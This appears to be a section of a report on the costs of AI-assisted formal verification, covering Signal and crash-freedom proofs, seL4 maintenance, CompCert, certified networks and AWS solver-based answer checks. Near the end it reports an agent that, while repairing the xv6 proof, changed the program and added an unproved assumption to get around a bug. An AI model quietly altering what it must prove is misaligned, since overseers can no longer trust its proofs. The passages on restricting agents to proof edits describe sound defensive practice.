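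Anthropic also failed to prove some of its targets, and is publishing the specifications for these. The price of the successful proofs should include the cost of the failed attempts. If a company has to attempt 300 proofs to get 239, each finished proof costs about 25% more than the bill for that proof alone.

Choosing RISC-V probably saved money. Leip notes that x86, the design used in most PCs and servers, is much more widely used but notably harder to model. A proof about a library's RISC-V version does not automatically apply to its x86 version, because the compiler produces different instructions for each. Zellic and V12, the firms behind the x86 proof described earlier, are combining leading AI models with expert guidance to build a reusable method for x86. A good model of a processor can be reused for every later program, so the first customer should not have to pay its full cost.

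### Signal's security down to machine code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof Code tried to prove much deeper properties of the cryptographic core of the messaging app Signal. The theorems concern what an attacker can learn. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys still can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

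Chaudhuri and colleagues used one agent to write specifications under human guidance and others to search for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification, so a prover could not make its task easier by changing the specification. The team left Signal's code unmodified and proved properties of the machine instructions for AArch64, the processor design used in most phones.

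The page description of DeepMind's announcement, by Kohli and Chaudhuri, gives the size of the proof as "over three million lines", while the technical paper gives about 6.5 million. The paper's figure is the better one to use because the paper counts the 26,000 trusted lines separately.

Chaudhuri and colleagues' process took four weeks, and people reviewed only about 1% of the codebase, according to a report of DeepMind's figures. DeepMind says comparable tasks used to take expert teams years. As a test, the team used a separate copy of the code to reintroduce two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Two bugs are too few to estimate how many it would miss, but the test shows that the specifications were strong enough to exclude at least these real mistakes.

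The theorem covers only the small test program described earlier, but it comes closer than the crash-freedom project to what a buyer of secure messaging wants, because a program can run without crashing and still send its secret keys to an attacker.

### From person-years and tokens to money

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text roughly the size of a short word. A simple formula gives the computing cost of a proof:

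```
computing cost = L × t × k × P / 1,000,000

L = lines in the finished proof
t = tokens per line
k = tokens paid for, per token in the finished proof
P = price in dollars of a million tokens
```

The factor k covers failed attempts, the agent's reasoning, and the text it has to read. A rough estimate can use 10 tokens per line, $25 per million tokens, and k = 10. These values are illustrative, and k is by far the least certain.

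For the crash-freedom project, L is a billion. The finished text contains 10 billion tokens, so the project pays for 100 billion, which cost $2.5 million, or about $10,500 for each of the 239 entry points. For Signal, L is 6.5 million, so the project pays for 650 million tokens, which cost about $16,000.

The author lists give a crude idea of the labour. Anthropic's post lists 15 people. If all of them worked full time for four weeks, that would be 60 person-weeks, or about $290,000 at the salary assumed for seL4. DeepMind's technical paper lists nine people, whose four weeks would come to 36 person-weeks, or about $173,000. Some authors will have done much less than this, and people not listed may have helped.

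| Project | What the proof covers | Labour | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | Functional correctness of 7,500 lines of C | $5 million | Small | $5 million |
| Anthropic and Theorem | Crash freedom for 239 entry points | $0.29 million | $2.5 million | $2.8 million |
| AlphaProof Code | Main security properties of a Signal test program | $0.17 million | $0.02 million | $0.19 million |

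On these figures, one crash-freedom proof costs about $12,000, less than 1/400 of the cost of seL4's proof. The two aren't directly comparable, because seL4's proof establishes functional correctness, which is a much stronger property than crash freedom and needs a much larger proof. The Signal proof is closer to seL4's in difficulty and costs about 1/26 as much, but it covers a different program and a different kind of property. Nobody has published the cost of proving the same theorem about the same program both by hand and with AI.

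The totals also depend heavily on k. If the agents used 100 tokens for each token they kept, computing would cost about $160,000 for the Signal project and $25 million for the crash-freedom project. The latter comes to over $100,000 per entry point, which is too much for many small products. If Claude wrote short programs that generated much of the billion lines, the true cost could be far below $2.5 million. A company planning a proof would do better to measure k in a small trial than to rely on an average from other projects.

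Neither project's total includes the cost of building the tools. DeepMind had to develop AlphaProof Code and a mathematical model of the processor before the four weeks could produce anything. The seL4 figure of 20 person-years does include such research, so the table makes AI look somewhat cheaper than it is. If only seL4's 11 person-years of project-specific work are counted, the Signal proof is about 14 times cheaper instead of 26. Later customers may not have to pay the full development cost, because suppliers can spread it over many proofs.

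### The human work that remains

Reviewing even a small share of a very long proof takes a long time. If the 1% that people reviewed for Signal refers to the Lean code, it is about 65,000 lines. At 100 lines an hour, which is quick for dense mathematical text, the review would take 650 hours, or about 16 person-weeks. At $120 an hour, it would cost $78,000, almost half of the labour estimate in the table.

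An outside auditor would have less to read, because Lean can recheck the proofs while the auditor concentrates on the 26,000 trusted lines. At the same speed, reading those lines would take 260 hours and cost about $31,000. Buyers who trust the auditor can all rely on the same audit. Rechecking a billion-line proof is itself a sizeable job, since at 40 characters a line the text alone fills 40 gigabytes.

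The reviewers also need to be experts. DeepMind's authors include Jonathan Katz, who co-wrote a standard textbook on cryptography, and Anthropic's include Nickolai Zeldovich, whose group at MIT helped build a verified file system. A small company that makes scheduling software doesn't have such people, so it would have to hire a specialist firm and pay that firm's margin. It may find one easily, since Keles reports a sharp rise in verification start-ups and mentions that Harmonic now verifies C programs and hardware designs.

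AI lets each expert supervise far more proof work, so a few hundred specialists can serve many more products than they could in 2009. If demand grows faster than their capacity, their fees will rise, and review will make up a larger share of the total cost even as tokens get cheaper.

Much of Kleppmann's prediction came true within a year. Proofs about widely used code became much cheaper, and large companies began to produce them. People still chose and approved the specifications for Signal, so the process was not fully automated. Kleppmann expected the main obstacle to soon be cultural, because engineers would take time to realise that verification had become practical. The figures above suggest that price will remain an obstacle for some products. A proof that costs $190,000 adds 19 cents per copy to a program that sells a million copies, and $1,900 per copy to a specialised tool with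 100 customers.

Saving time may be worth as much to a seller as saving money. A four-week proof can be finished between two releases of a product, but a proof that took several years would cover a version that rivals had long since surpassed.

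## Measure what the product loses in speed, accuracy and features

A slower product costs its users money every time they run it. If a company spends $10 million a year on the computers that run a program, a verified version that takes 15% longer per job would add about $1.5 million a year. That is almost eight times the estimated $190,000 cost of the whole Signal proof.

How much a product loses depends mainly on what the seller verifies. Verified software can run as fast as unverified rivals, and sometimes faster. Neural networks trained for certification make many more mistakes than ordinary ones. Checking an AI model's outputs doesn't make the model worse, but the check can hold back many correct answers.

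### Why a proof need not slow a program down

A proof adds nothing to the running program. The seller runs the proof checker on the proof of `find` before shipping the product, and the customer's computer never loads the proof. When programmers write loop invariants inside the code, as in Dafny, the compiler leaves them out of the program it produces. Google DeepMind left Signal's code unmodified, so the verified code runs as fast as it did before.

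A product loses speed when developers choose a simpler, slower design because it is easier to prove. `find` looks at every item in turn, so searching a million items may take a million comparisons. If the list is sorted, a program can compare `v` with the middle item, discard half the list and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons. The proof is harder because it has to show that the discarded half does not contain `v`. A team with few proof engineers might keep the slow version, but there is less reason to do so now that AI can write the harder proof.

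Programs that improve other programs need proofs too. The verified compiler CompCert, for example, comes with a proof that the machine instructions it produces behave as the original C program prescribes. Ordinary compilers such as GCC apply many optimisations, which are rewrites that make the program faster. Each one that the CompCert developers add needs its own proof, so they have added fewer. They measured the effect on their own set of test programs, and CompCert's website gives these results:

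| Setting of GCC, version 4 | Speed of CompCert's programs by comparison |
|---|---|
| No optimisation | At least twice as fast |
| Level 1 | About 10% slower |
| Level 2 | About 15% slower |
| Level 3 | About 20% slower |

CompCert's speed loss is greater for programs that do a lot of matrix calculation, because it lacks aggressive loop optimisations. The gap is similar for versions of GCC newer than GCC 4. On 64-bit ARM processors, the CompCert manual puts the speed of CompCert's compiled code at about 90% of GCC 11's at optimisation level 1.

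Monniaux (2023), in *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler*, compared a version of CompCert that had extra optimisations with GCC at level 2 on a small ARM processor. Programs compiled with CompCert needed 10% more processor cycles on average, but individual results ranged from 23% fewer to 87% more. The extra optimisations had cut the cycles by 16% on average. Much of CompCert's penalty therefore comes from lacking optimisations that nobody has yet proved correct, and proofs that take less work should shrink it.

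Whether CompCert is slow also depends on what the buyer would use instead. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021) reports that makers of aircraft software often switch off almost all compiler optimisations because this makes the software easier to get approved. For them, CompCert is the faster choice. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, reports on its page *Formally verified compilation* a processor load about 28% lower than with a conventional compiler, based on worst-case running times. The 2021 paper adds that CompCert's moderate optimisation puts off makers of less critical devices, who can use GCC with full optimisation.

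### How Amazon's verified engine became faster

The best evidence that a verified product can be faster than the one it replaces comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Its authorisation engine decides whether to allow each request from a customer's program, such as a request to read a file. AWS calls it more than a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how Amazon spent four years writing a verified replacement in Dafny, which was then compiled to Java. The new engine went live in 2024 and was three times faster. The average time per decision fell by 65% across all services. On four busy services, the time within which 99% of decisions finish fell by 83%.

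AWS reports a lower figure, 50% faster, in *An unexpected discovery* but doesn't explain how it measured this. Chakarov and colleagues' numbers are more informative because they come from comparing live traffic in the weeks before and after the switch.

A slow specification can still lead to a fast program, as the engine's wildcard matching shows. Customers write permission rules with wildcards, so that `photo-*.jpg` matches any name that starts with "photo-" and ends with ".jpg". The specification defines matching in a few lines. At each star, it tries ending the star's match there, and also tries extending it by one character and repeating the choice. This is easy to read, but in the worst case the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the text. The engineers wrote a second version whose running time grows only with the square of the length, and proved that both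 give the same result for every pattern and text. The fast version is 220 lines of Dafny, 111 of which are proof text that the compiler removes.

A proof also lets programmers remove precautions. Many languages check before every read that the position is inside the list. The proof about `find` already establishes that 0 ≤ i < length(xs), so a compiler could leave that check out. A careful programmer copies a list before passing it to another part of a program, in case that part changes it. Amazon's engineers dropped the copy where they could prove that nothing changed the data. They also removed repeated calculations, and they never saw an optimisation cause a wrong decision.

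Verification can't be credited with the whole gain. The engine was already faster after the first rewrite, before the engineers tuned it on live traffic, and an unverified rewrite might have achieved some of the same improvement. Nobody built one, so the effect of verification can't be separated from the effect of rewriting. However, Amazon had become wary of making complex changes to the old engine in case they disrupted customers, so an unverified rewrite might never have gone live.

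Dafny's standard compiler produces Java that is hard to read and can be slow, partly because it replaces Java's efficient built-in lists with its own. Amazon's team therefore built a compiler for a subset of Dafny, and about a third of the project's effort went into compilation. A small company that relied on the standard compiler could have ended up with a correct engine that was slower than the old one.

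### Features that verified software leaves out

Developers sometimes drop a feature to make a proof easier. Amazon's engineers decided that their engine could ignore milliseconds in dates and times, since changes to permissions take seconds to spread through the cloud. But the old engine used milliseconds, and this led to different decisions when the team ran both engines on the same live requests. The comparison exposed seven mismatches, all due to gaps or errors in the specification, and the engineers fixed them. By the end, the two engines agreed on 10¹⁵ requests. A company without an old product and a huge stream of requests would find such omissions later, probably from customer complaints.

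CompCert leaves out a few features of C. It rejects arrays whose length is set at run time, and it doesn't guarantee that two functions for jumping out of nested code will work. Its proof also covers only programs compiled entirely with CompCert, so it no longer applies if a customer links in a library compiled with GCC.

Limiting a product to one processor core can slow it far more. Anthropic's crash-freedom proofs cover only single-threaded programs, and seL4's original proof assumed a single core. On one core, a proof can follow the program's steps in order. When two cores share memory, the proof has to cover every way their steps can interleave. Two sequences of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Engineers can handle this by finding invariants that hold in any order, but this takes more work.

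A rival that spreads a job over eight cores can finish it up to eight times faster, a much larger gap than CompCert's 20%. The restriction to one core matters for software that processes video or trains models, but much less for a file reader that finishes in a few milliseconds or a server that can run a separate copy of the program on each core.

### How to prove something about a neural network

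To verify a neural network, engineers pick a region of inputs, such as all pictures that differ slightly from a given one, and prove that the network's output stays within certain bounds across that region.

For example, a tiny network might have one input x and two units, the small calculations that make up a network. The first unit computes a = max(0, x), the second computes b = max(0, −x), and the output is y = a + b. Suppose noise can put x anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network gives the wrong answer if y reaches 1.5.

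The quick method calculates a range for each unit and then combines the ranges. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. Since y could exceed 1.5 within that range, the method can't rule out a wrong answer. But the two units are never large at the same time, and the separate ranges don't capture this.

The exact method splits the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, then a is 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The output never reaches 1.5, so the network is safe.

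Each unit of this type has two cases, so a network with n of them can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Thirty units can give more than a billion. Solvers can skip many combinations, because a small change to the input leaves most units on the same side of zero, but large networks still have too many to check. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues report in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that even simple analyses can take from a few seconds to several days. Approximate methods handle larger networks and never approve an unsafe one, but like the quick method above, they fail to approve some safe ones.

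Researchers can verify only networks that are small by current standards. Dolcetti and colleagues note that the benchmarks in VNN-COMP, a regular competition between verification tools, have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Large language models can have hundreds of billions. A specialised tool may need only a small network, though. For example, researchers have proved that a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft meets safety rules in the manoeuvres it recommends.

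### What certification costs in accuracy

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by penalising it whenever the calculated bounds leave room for a wrong answer, even if it classified the training image correctly. This pushes the network towards functions that change little when the input changes, which are easier to bound but can't make the fine distinctions that an accurate classifier needs. Dolcetti and colleagues cite research showing that these methods improve certified accuracy but lead to "drastically reduced standard accuracy on clean inputs".

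The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, trucks and ships. Each colour value in a picture runs from 0 to 255. The table gives approximate results for methods published by 2024.

| Training | Change allowed in each colour value | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Over 95% | Almost 0% for either change below |
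| Certified | Up to 2 | About 80% | About 63% |
| Certified | Up to 8 | About 53% | About 35% |

To get a guarantee against a change of 8, which people can barely see, the seller has to accept a network that misclassifies nearly half of all unaltered pictures. An ordinary network misclassifies fewer than one in 20.

A certified network can still be the better choice if people tamper with enough of the pictures. Suppose an attacker who makes changes this small always fools the ordinary network, and the certified network gets only its certified share of the altered pictures right. If a is the share of altered pictures, the certified network for changes of up to 8 is more accurate when

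```
53(1 − a) + 35a > 95(1 − a)
```

This holds when a is above about 55%. For changes of up to 2, the same calculation gives about 19%. Few products face so many attacks. A seller can also make an ordinary network harder to fool by training it on altered pictures, without proving anything about it, so the real thresholds are probably higher.

The guarantee also covers only one kind of attack. Someone can try to get past a face-recognition system by wearing glasses, which change some colour values by far more than 8. Tampering with medical scans is rare and a wrong diagnosis is serious, so the loss of accuracy is hard to justify in a scan reader. Certified networks are more promising for tools such as collision-avoidance systems, where the input is a handful of measurements and the specification covers everything the tool will meet.

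### How a solver checks an AI's answers

An output check avoids this loss because it does not change the network. The best-documented commercial example is Automated Reasoning checks, which AWS sells as part of Amazon Bedrock, its service for running AI models. A company uploads a document of its rules, and the check tests whether a chatbot's answers agree with them.

A language model first translates the document into logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives an example about parental leave, in which `eligibleForParentalLeave` is true if `isFullTime` is true and `tenureMonths` is more than 12. Someone who knows the company's policy should review the translation, since a mistake here will affect every later answer.

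When the chatbot replies to a customer, other language models translate the question and the reply into the same variables. Suppose a full-time employee who has worked there for 18 months asks whether they can take parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. The facts become `isFullTime` = true and `tenureMonths` = 18, and the claim becomes `eligibleForParentalLeave` = true. A solver then searches for a case in which the rule and the facts hold but the claim is false, and finds none, so the claim is valid.

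Now suppose an employee with eight months of service asks if they are eligible, and the chatbot correctly says no. The rule states who is eligible but not that everyone else is ineligible. The solver finds one case in which the employee is eligible and another in which they are not, so it can't confirm the answer. People would read "after 12 months" as "only after 12 months", but a solver uses only what the rules state.

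The service can return seven results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and the facts |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts them |
| Satisfiable | The claim may be true or false, depending on facts that nobody gave |
| Impossible | The facts contradict the rules or each other |
| Translation ambiguous | The language models disagree about what the text means |
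| Too complex | The text or the logic exceeds the service's limits |
| No translations | The rules have no variables for what the text is about |

The last three results mean the service has not judged the answer. Even a valid result covers only what the variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service might approve this if the rules mention doctors' notes but have no variable for whether they are genuine.

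Solvers are particularly good at handling rules that interact. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe a park that charges $50, with 25% off in the low season and 40% off for seniors. Anyone who gets a discount pays a $10 fee, and tax adds 10%. Visitors can also buy credits for 60 cents, each of which covers a dollar of admission, but using them caps the discount at 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks to visit in the low season, and the chatbot says this isn't enough. Without credits the price is $35.75, so the answer looks right, but with 15 credits the total falls to $35.34. The solver found this option, while two of Anthropic's Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer.

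### What the 99% figure measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the service, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure. An and colleagues, who built the service, measured something other than the share of answers it judges correctly, though a buyer might read the figure that way.

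The researchers used 563 questions with answers about policy documents and checked each one three times, for 1,689 decisions. The service approved 169 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. It held back 548 wrong answers and 962 correct ones. The researchers define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. This service scored 99.4%, because 10 of its 1,689 decisions (0.6%) were wrong approvals.

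Other measures of the same decisions look much worse. The service's recall, the share of correct answers it approved, was only 14.9%. Of the answers it approved, 5.6% were wrong. About 42% of all its decisions were right.

Most of these refusals probably come from the translation rather than the solver. According to AWS's documentation, when someone is sure the rules are correct, an unexpected result most likely comes from the translation. By default, the service approves an answer only if three translations agree. Using one translation instead of three nearly doubled recall, to 28.0%, but raised the number of wrong approvals from 10 to 27.

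The unverified alternative to the service is a language model that reads the policy and judges the answer directly. An and colleagues tested several, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra time to reason, which approved 622 correct answers and 49 wrong ones. Its approvals were wrong 7.3% of the time, not much worse than the solver-based service's 5.6%. It approved almost four times as many correct answers as the service, and nearly five times as many wrong ones.

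The comparison is limited because the researchers created the wrong answers by altering correct ones, so these may differ from the mistakes chatbots make. They also used rules that nobody had reviewed. When people spent several hours correcting the rules for an airline's refund policy, recall rose from 25% to 45.5%, and the service approved none of the 18 wrong answers. With so few wrong answers, though, a true wrong-approval rate as high as 15% could produce the same result by chance. The people who corrected the rules also had access to about two thirds of the test questions.

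The check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, according to An and colleagues. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* says that the service works only in US English and may fail on calculations with exponents. The service needs the complete answer, so a chatbot can't display its reply word by word as it writes. It doesn't protect against customers who try to manipulate the chatbot, so AWS recommends a separate filter for that.

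### When refusals cost more than the check

The check itself is cheap. AWS charges $0.17 per 1,000 text units for each set of rules, according to its *Amazon Bedrock* price list. A text unit is up to 1,000 characters. A 200-character question and a 1,500-character answer take three units, so checking them against one set of rules costs about a twentieth of a cent.

Suppose a lender's chatbot handles 100,000 questions a month and gets 90% of them right. The check costs 100,000 × 3 × $0.17 / 1,000 = $51 a month. The lender passes every answer that the check doesn't approve to an employee. If the employee costs $30 an hour and takes six minutes, each one costs $3. That is a guess, but at $3 each, having people review a tenth of 100,000 monthly conversations would cost $360,000 a year, which fits the estimate of hundreds of thousands of dollars in *Prove It, Part 1* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues,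 2026).

The table applies the benchmark's error rates to the lender's 90,000 correct and 10,000 wrong answers.

| Each month | No check | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Solver-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that reach customers | 10,000 | 880 | 180 |
| Correct answers sent to employees | 0 | 40,500 | 76,590 |
| All answers sent to employees | 0 | 49,620 | 86,410 |
| Cost of employees | $0 | $148,860 | $259,230 |

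The solver-based check blocks correct answers, which costs the lender $229,770 a month, about 4,500 times the price of the check. With so many answers blocked, employees handle 86% of the questions and the chatbot saves little work.

The solver-based check stops 700 more wrong answers than the judge and costs $110,370 more, or about $158 for each extra wrong answer it stops. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A chatbot that tells a customer they qualify for a mortgage with 8% down, when the lender requires 20%, could easily cause more than $158 of harm, but one that gives the wrong opening hours could not.

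Reviewing the rules considerably improves the cost comparison. If the 45.5% recall from the airline test carried over to the lender, and no wrong answers got through, the check would send 59,050 answers to employees at a cost of $177,150. That is $28,290 more than the judge, or about $32 for each extra wrong answer stopped. The several hours of expert time would be well worth the cost, but this estimate relies on a small airline test, and the judge was measured on a different test.

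The lender can also have the chatbot rewrite a refused answer, using the solver's explanation of what went wrong. With the policies of six real businesses, An and colleagues raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Most of the gain came from answers that had left out a condition. On the benchmark, the share rose only from 10.5% to 23.6% after ten rounds. Each round requires another check, so three rounds add 15 to 45 seconds to the customer's wait.

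Most of these losses come from translating ordinary English into logic. An AI scheduler that assigns nurses to shifts doesn't need that translation, because its answer is already a list of names and times. A small program can check whether anyone works two shifts in a row and send a failing schedule back to the AI model before a person sees it. The hospital loses something only if the model can't find a schedule that passes, or if the rules forbid a schedule the staff would have been happy with.

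## Count the cost of every later change

After the hospital buys the nurse scheduler, staff will ask for new features, the law on working hours may change, and the seller will want to replace the AI model with a better one. Any of these changes can break a proof, and the seller then has to pay for a repair that an unverified rival doesn't need.

### What each kind of change breaks

A theorem about software covers one program, one specification and one model of the machine. If any of them changes, the old theorem no longer describes the product, even if the product still works. The function `find` shows how the repairs differ.

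Suppose a programmer rewrites `find` to search from the end of the list. Now i starts at length(xs) − 1 and goes down, so the proof engineer has to write an entirely new proof that i never becomes too large and that the loop stops before i falls below 0.

Suppose instead that the specification changes because customers want the first position of `v` when it appears more than once. The original function already meets the new specification, and the loop invariant from the earlier proof (`v` is at no position before i) is enough to prove it. The backwards version returns the last position, so someone must rewrite it before it can be proved correct.

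The machine can change too. The proof treats i as a whole number with no upper limit. If a processor stores i in 32 bits, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 typically gives a negative number, and on a list longer than that the function would read memory outside the list. The engineer has to limit the length of the list or use a larger counter, then prove the theorem again.

Sellers don't control all of these changes. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, notes that updating a standard library can break proofs that depend on it. If a proof is about compiled code, editing one line can also change the addresses of later instructions, and proof steps that name those addresses then fail.

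### What changes cost the seL4 team

The seL4 developers have updated their proofs continually since 2009, according to a post on the seL4 mailing list. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) gives the effort for several changes, all made by hand. The last column uses the salary assumed earlier.

| Change | Work to update the proofs | Cost at $250,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
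| A small, local optimisation | 2–3 days | $2,000–$3,000 |
| A system call that combines several existing ones | Under a quarter of a person-month | Under $5,200 |
| Reply capabilities | About 1 person-year | $250,000 |
| A specification with fewer open choices | 18.5 person-months | $385,000 |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5–2 person-years | $375,000–$500,000 |

Each of the first two changes took about a day to program. Reply capabilities affected less than 5% of the code, yet updating the proofs took a person-year. A capability is a permission to use something the kernel controls, and a reply capability lets a program answer one message and then disappears. Before this change, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only in carefully controlled places, where the proof had already established many facts that made this safe. The new feature created them during message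 delivery, so the developers had to prove those facts again for many new paths through the code. Some of the facts were false on those paths, so the developers had to change some invariants and reprove them for the whole kernel.

A rough count shows why some changes can require much more proof work than others. If a kernel has 100 operations and 50 invariants, the proof must show that each operation preserves each invariant, so there are 5,000 facts to prove. A new operation adds 50 facts, and a new invariant adds 100. A change that alters ten invariants reopens 1,000 facts, even if it touches only a few lines of code.

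The developers spent almost all of the 18.5 person-months on the specification and proofs. They wanted to prove that one program can't learn another's secrets, but the old specification left some of the kernel's choices open, and a secret could have influenced an open choice without violating the specification. They had to settle those choices and then repair the proof of functional correctness.

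Verification also saves some maintenance. The seL4 developers no longer have to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, which are a frequent reason for changing ordinary software.

### Keeping up with a weekly release

An unverified rival can ship a new version every week once its tests pass. If updating proofs took as long as it did for seL4, a seller of a verified tool who made one small optimisation a week would need a proof engineer for about 130 days a year. One larger feature could occupy another engineer for the whole year.

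The seL4 team made fewer changes and made them later. It tried new ideas in an experimental branch and moved them into the main kernel only after discussing them with the verification team, so the verified kernel lagged behind. By 2014, the verified code for passing a short message took 227 processor cycles, while the best unverified version took 188. The developers saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but the gains were small and each repair cost money. *QED at Large* quotes a 2013 review that called the proof "a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel". According to the mailing list, customers who want a verified feature that isn't already planned have to bring funding.

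### How AI changes the repair bill

Machines can now do many of these repairs. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to verify the compiled RISC-V code of xv6, a small teaching operating system. The system has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq.

During the 102-day project, the team moved the proof to a new version of xv6 26 times, or about once every four days. The median of the 25 updates the team could measure took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts from a person. Together, those 25 took 39.5 hours, or 1.8% of the agents' time on the project. Rebuilding and rechecking everything takes another 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, so a weekly release is feasible.

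The researchers spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. If 1.8% of that went on updates, each one cost about $2. A company paying by the token would probably pay much more, because the agents processed 174 billion input tokens, nearly all of them repeated text that the system had stored. At an illustrative price of 50 cents per million tokens, an average update would cost about $63, which is still a small fraction of a proof engineer's daily cost.

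These figures are probably too low for a commercial seller. The researchers made the updates while they were still building the proof, so there was less of it to repair after the early ones. They were also experts who knew what to ask for, and they weren't adding major features to xv6. The longest update took 12.2 hours, because a new check in the C code changed the specification as well as the addresses. Changes to the mathematical model of the processor took between 0.8 and 10.9 hours.

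Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that redesign remained slow. Agents wrote new specifications and proofs with little supervision but needed careful direction to revise old ones. Changing existing specifications took longest because many files depended on them. Several times, an agent spent days adding supporting facts without getting closer to a proof. The researchers had to discard its work and start again with a more precise goal, and in three cases they needed three attempts.

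*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026) measured how often a proof still works after a programmer reorganises code without changing its behaviour. Mandiga and Li made 458 variants of small Lean programs, had Lean certify that each behaved like the original, and rechecked the old proofs without editing them. When part or all of the program was moved into a separate function, only 4.3% of the human-written proofs still worked. For three specialised AI provers, the figure was between 13.3% and 26.8%.

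Changing a single name was enough to fix 51 of the 54 failures that the researchers tested this way in human-written proofs, and 58 of the 85 in AI-written proofs. But the programs were very short. Half of those with human-written proofs had only one line of code, so the repair rates may be much lower in a commercial product.

An agent may also change what it is supposed to prove when it repairs a proof. While working on xv6, one agent modified the operating system's code and added an unproved assumption, which got around a bug it hadn't noticed. *VerusWeave* (2026), a benchmark for repairing proofs about programs whose parts run at the same time, therefore lets agents edit the proof but not the program or the specification.

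A seller can enforce the same rule on every release. *Federated Formal Verification* (Falda, 2026) describes how the trading company Bullish rechecks its theorems whenever a programmer submits a change, and blocks the change if a proof no longer holds. The company treats its AI agents as untrusted. In 17 hours, the agents proved 26 statements that the company had previously assumed, work that Falda estimates would otherwise have taken five to seven person-months.

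### Replacing the AI model

For a narrow AI tool, the most frequent large change may be replacing the model. Whether the proof still holds afterward depends on what the seller proved.

The nurse scheduler's output checker has a proof that every schedule it accepts obeys the rules. The proof holds whether the schedule comes from the old model, a new model or a person, so the seller can replace the model as soon as a better one appears and keep the proof. The seller still has to test how many of the new model's schedules pass and whether staff like them.

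If the programmer wrote the rules into the checker, a new law requires a new checker and a new proof. The seller can avoid this by writing a checker that reads the rules from a list and proving it correct for every possible list. The hospital can then change a weekly limit from 48 hours to 40 without a new proof, as long as the checker supports that kind of rule.

Compilers can use a similar design. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), a verified program checks certificates about the compiler's work. The agent has to update the correctness proof only when a repair affects the code that the proof covers.

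AWS's solver-based check still works if the chatbot changes. But if AWS replaces the language models that translate answers into logic, the rate of wrong approvals may change, and the lender from the previous section should measure that rate again.

A proof about a neural network's weights (its parameters) no longer applies after retraining changes them. The tiny network in the previous section computed y = a + b, and the proof showed that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Suppose retraining changes the output to y = 2a + b. For positive x, y is now 2x instead of x, so it can reach 2, above the danger level of 1.5. If retraining had instead produced y = 1.2a + b, the network would still be safe, but someone would have to rerun the analysis to know that. For a certified image classifier, the computer has to repeat the analysis for each test image, and the certified accuracy may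 fall. A seller who retrains monthly pays for this each time, just as an unverified rival pays to repeat its tests.

### When the safety tax falls over time

Dalrymple and colleagues expect reuse to lower the cost of verifying each new AI system, though only under some of the approaches they discuss. They argue that testing offers no such saving, because developers presumably have to pay for a thorough and expensive set of safety tests again with each new system, which creates a temptation to cut corners.

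Let F be the cost of the first specification and proof, r the cost of updating the proof for each new version, and e the cost of the testing that the proof replaces. After n versions, verification has cost F + nr and testing has cost ne. Verification is cheaper when

```
n > F / (e − r)     provided that r is less than e
```

Suppose F is $190,000, the earlier estimate for Signal, and r is $2,000, which allows for some expert time with each AI repair. If each round of testing costs $20,000, verification becomes cheaper at the 11th version. If testing costs only $3,000, that takes more than 190 versions. If updates need seL4's person-year of manual work, r exceeds e and verification never becomes cheaper.

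The argument is therefore strongest against expensive testing by people, such as specialists hired to attack each new system, and much weaker against automated tests, which developers can also reuse. A company that has written 10,000 tests for a file reader can run them on the next version for a few dollars.

The maintenance figures support the claim that AI has made r small, but only while the specification stays much the same, as it does for a file reader whose format is settled. They don't support it for a start-up's product that gains new features every week, because each feature needs a new specification and may break old invariants.

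Reusing earlier work also saves much of the effort, but not all of it. The seL4 developers estimated that verifying a second, similar kernel would take them 6 person-years instead of 20. Their proof that programs can't tamper with each other's data took 7.4 person-months because it built on the proof of functional correctness. They estimated that it would have taken about ten times the effort otherwise. In the xv6 project, about 21% of the lines that agents wrote concern the processor, the logic and programs in general, so another RISC-V project could reuse them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich later had an agent translate the whole proof into Lean, with far less supervision than the original needed. The new version was about half as long and took a fifth of the time to check, which should make later repairs easier too.

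Reuse works less well when customers want a property that nobody planned for. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) discusses how to extend seL4's proofs to attackers who learn secrets by measuring how long operations take. By then the proofs ran to well over a million lines, none written with timing in mind. The paper proposes changing the existing proofs as little as possible, because redoing them would cost too much.

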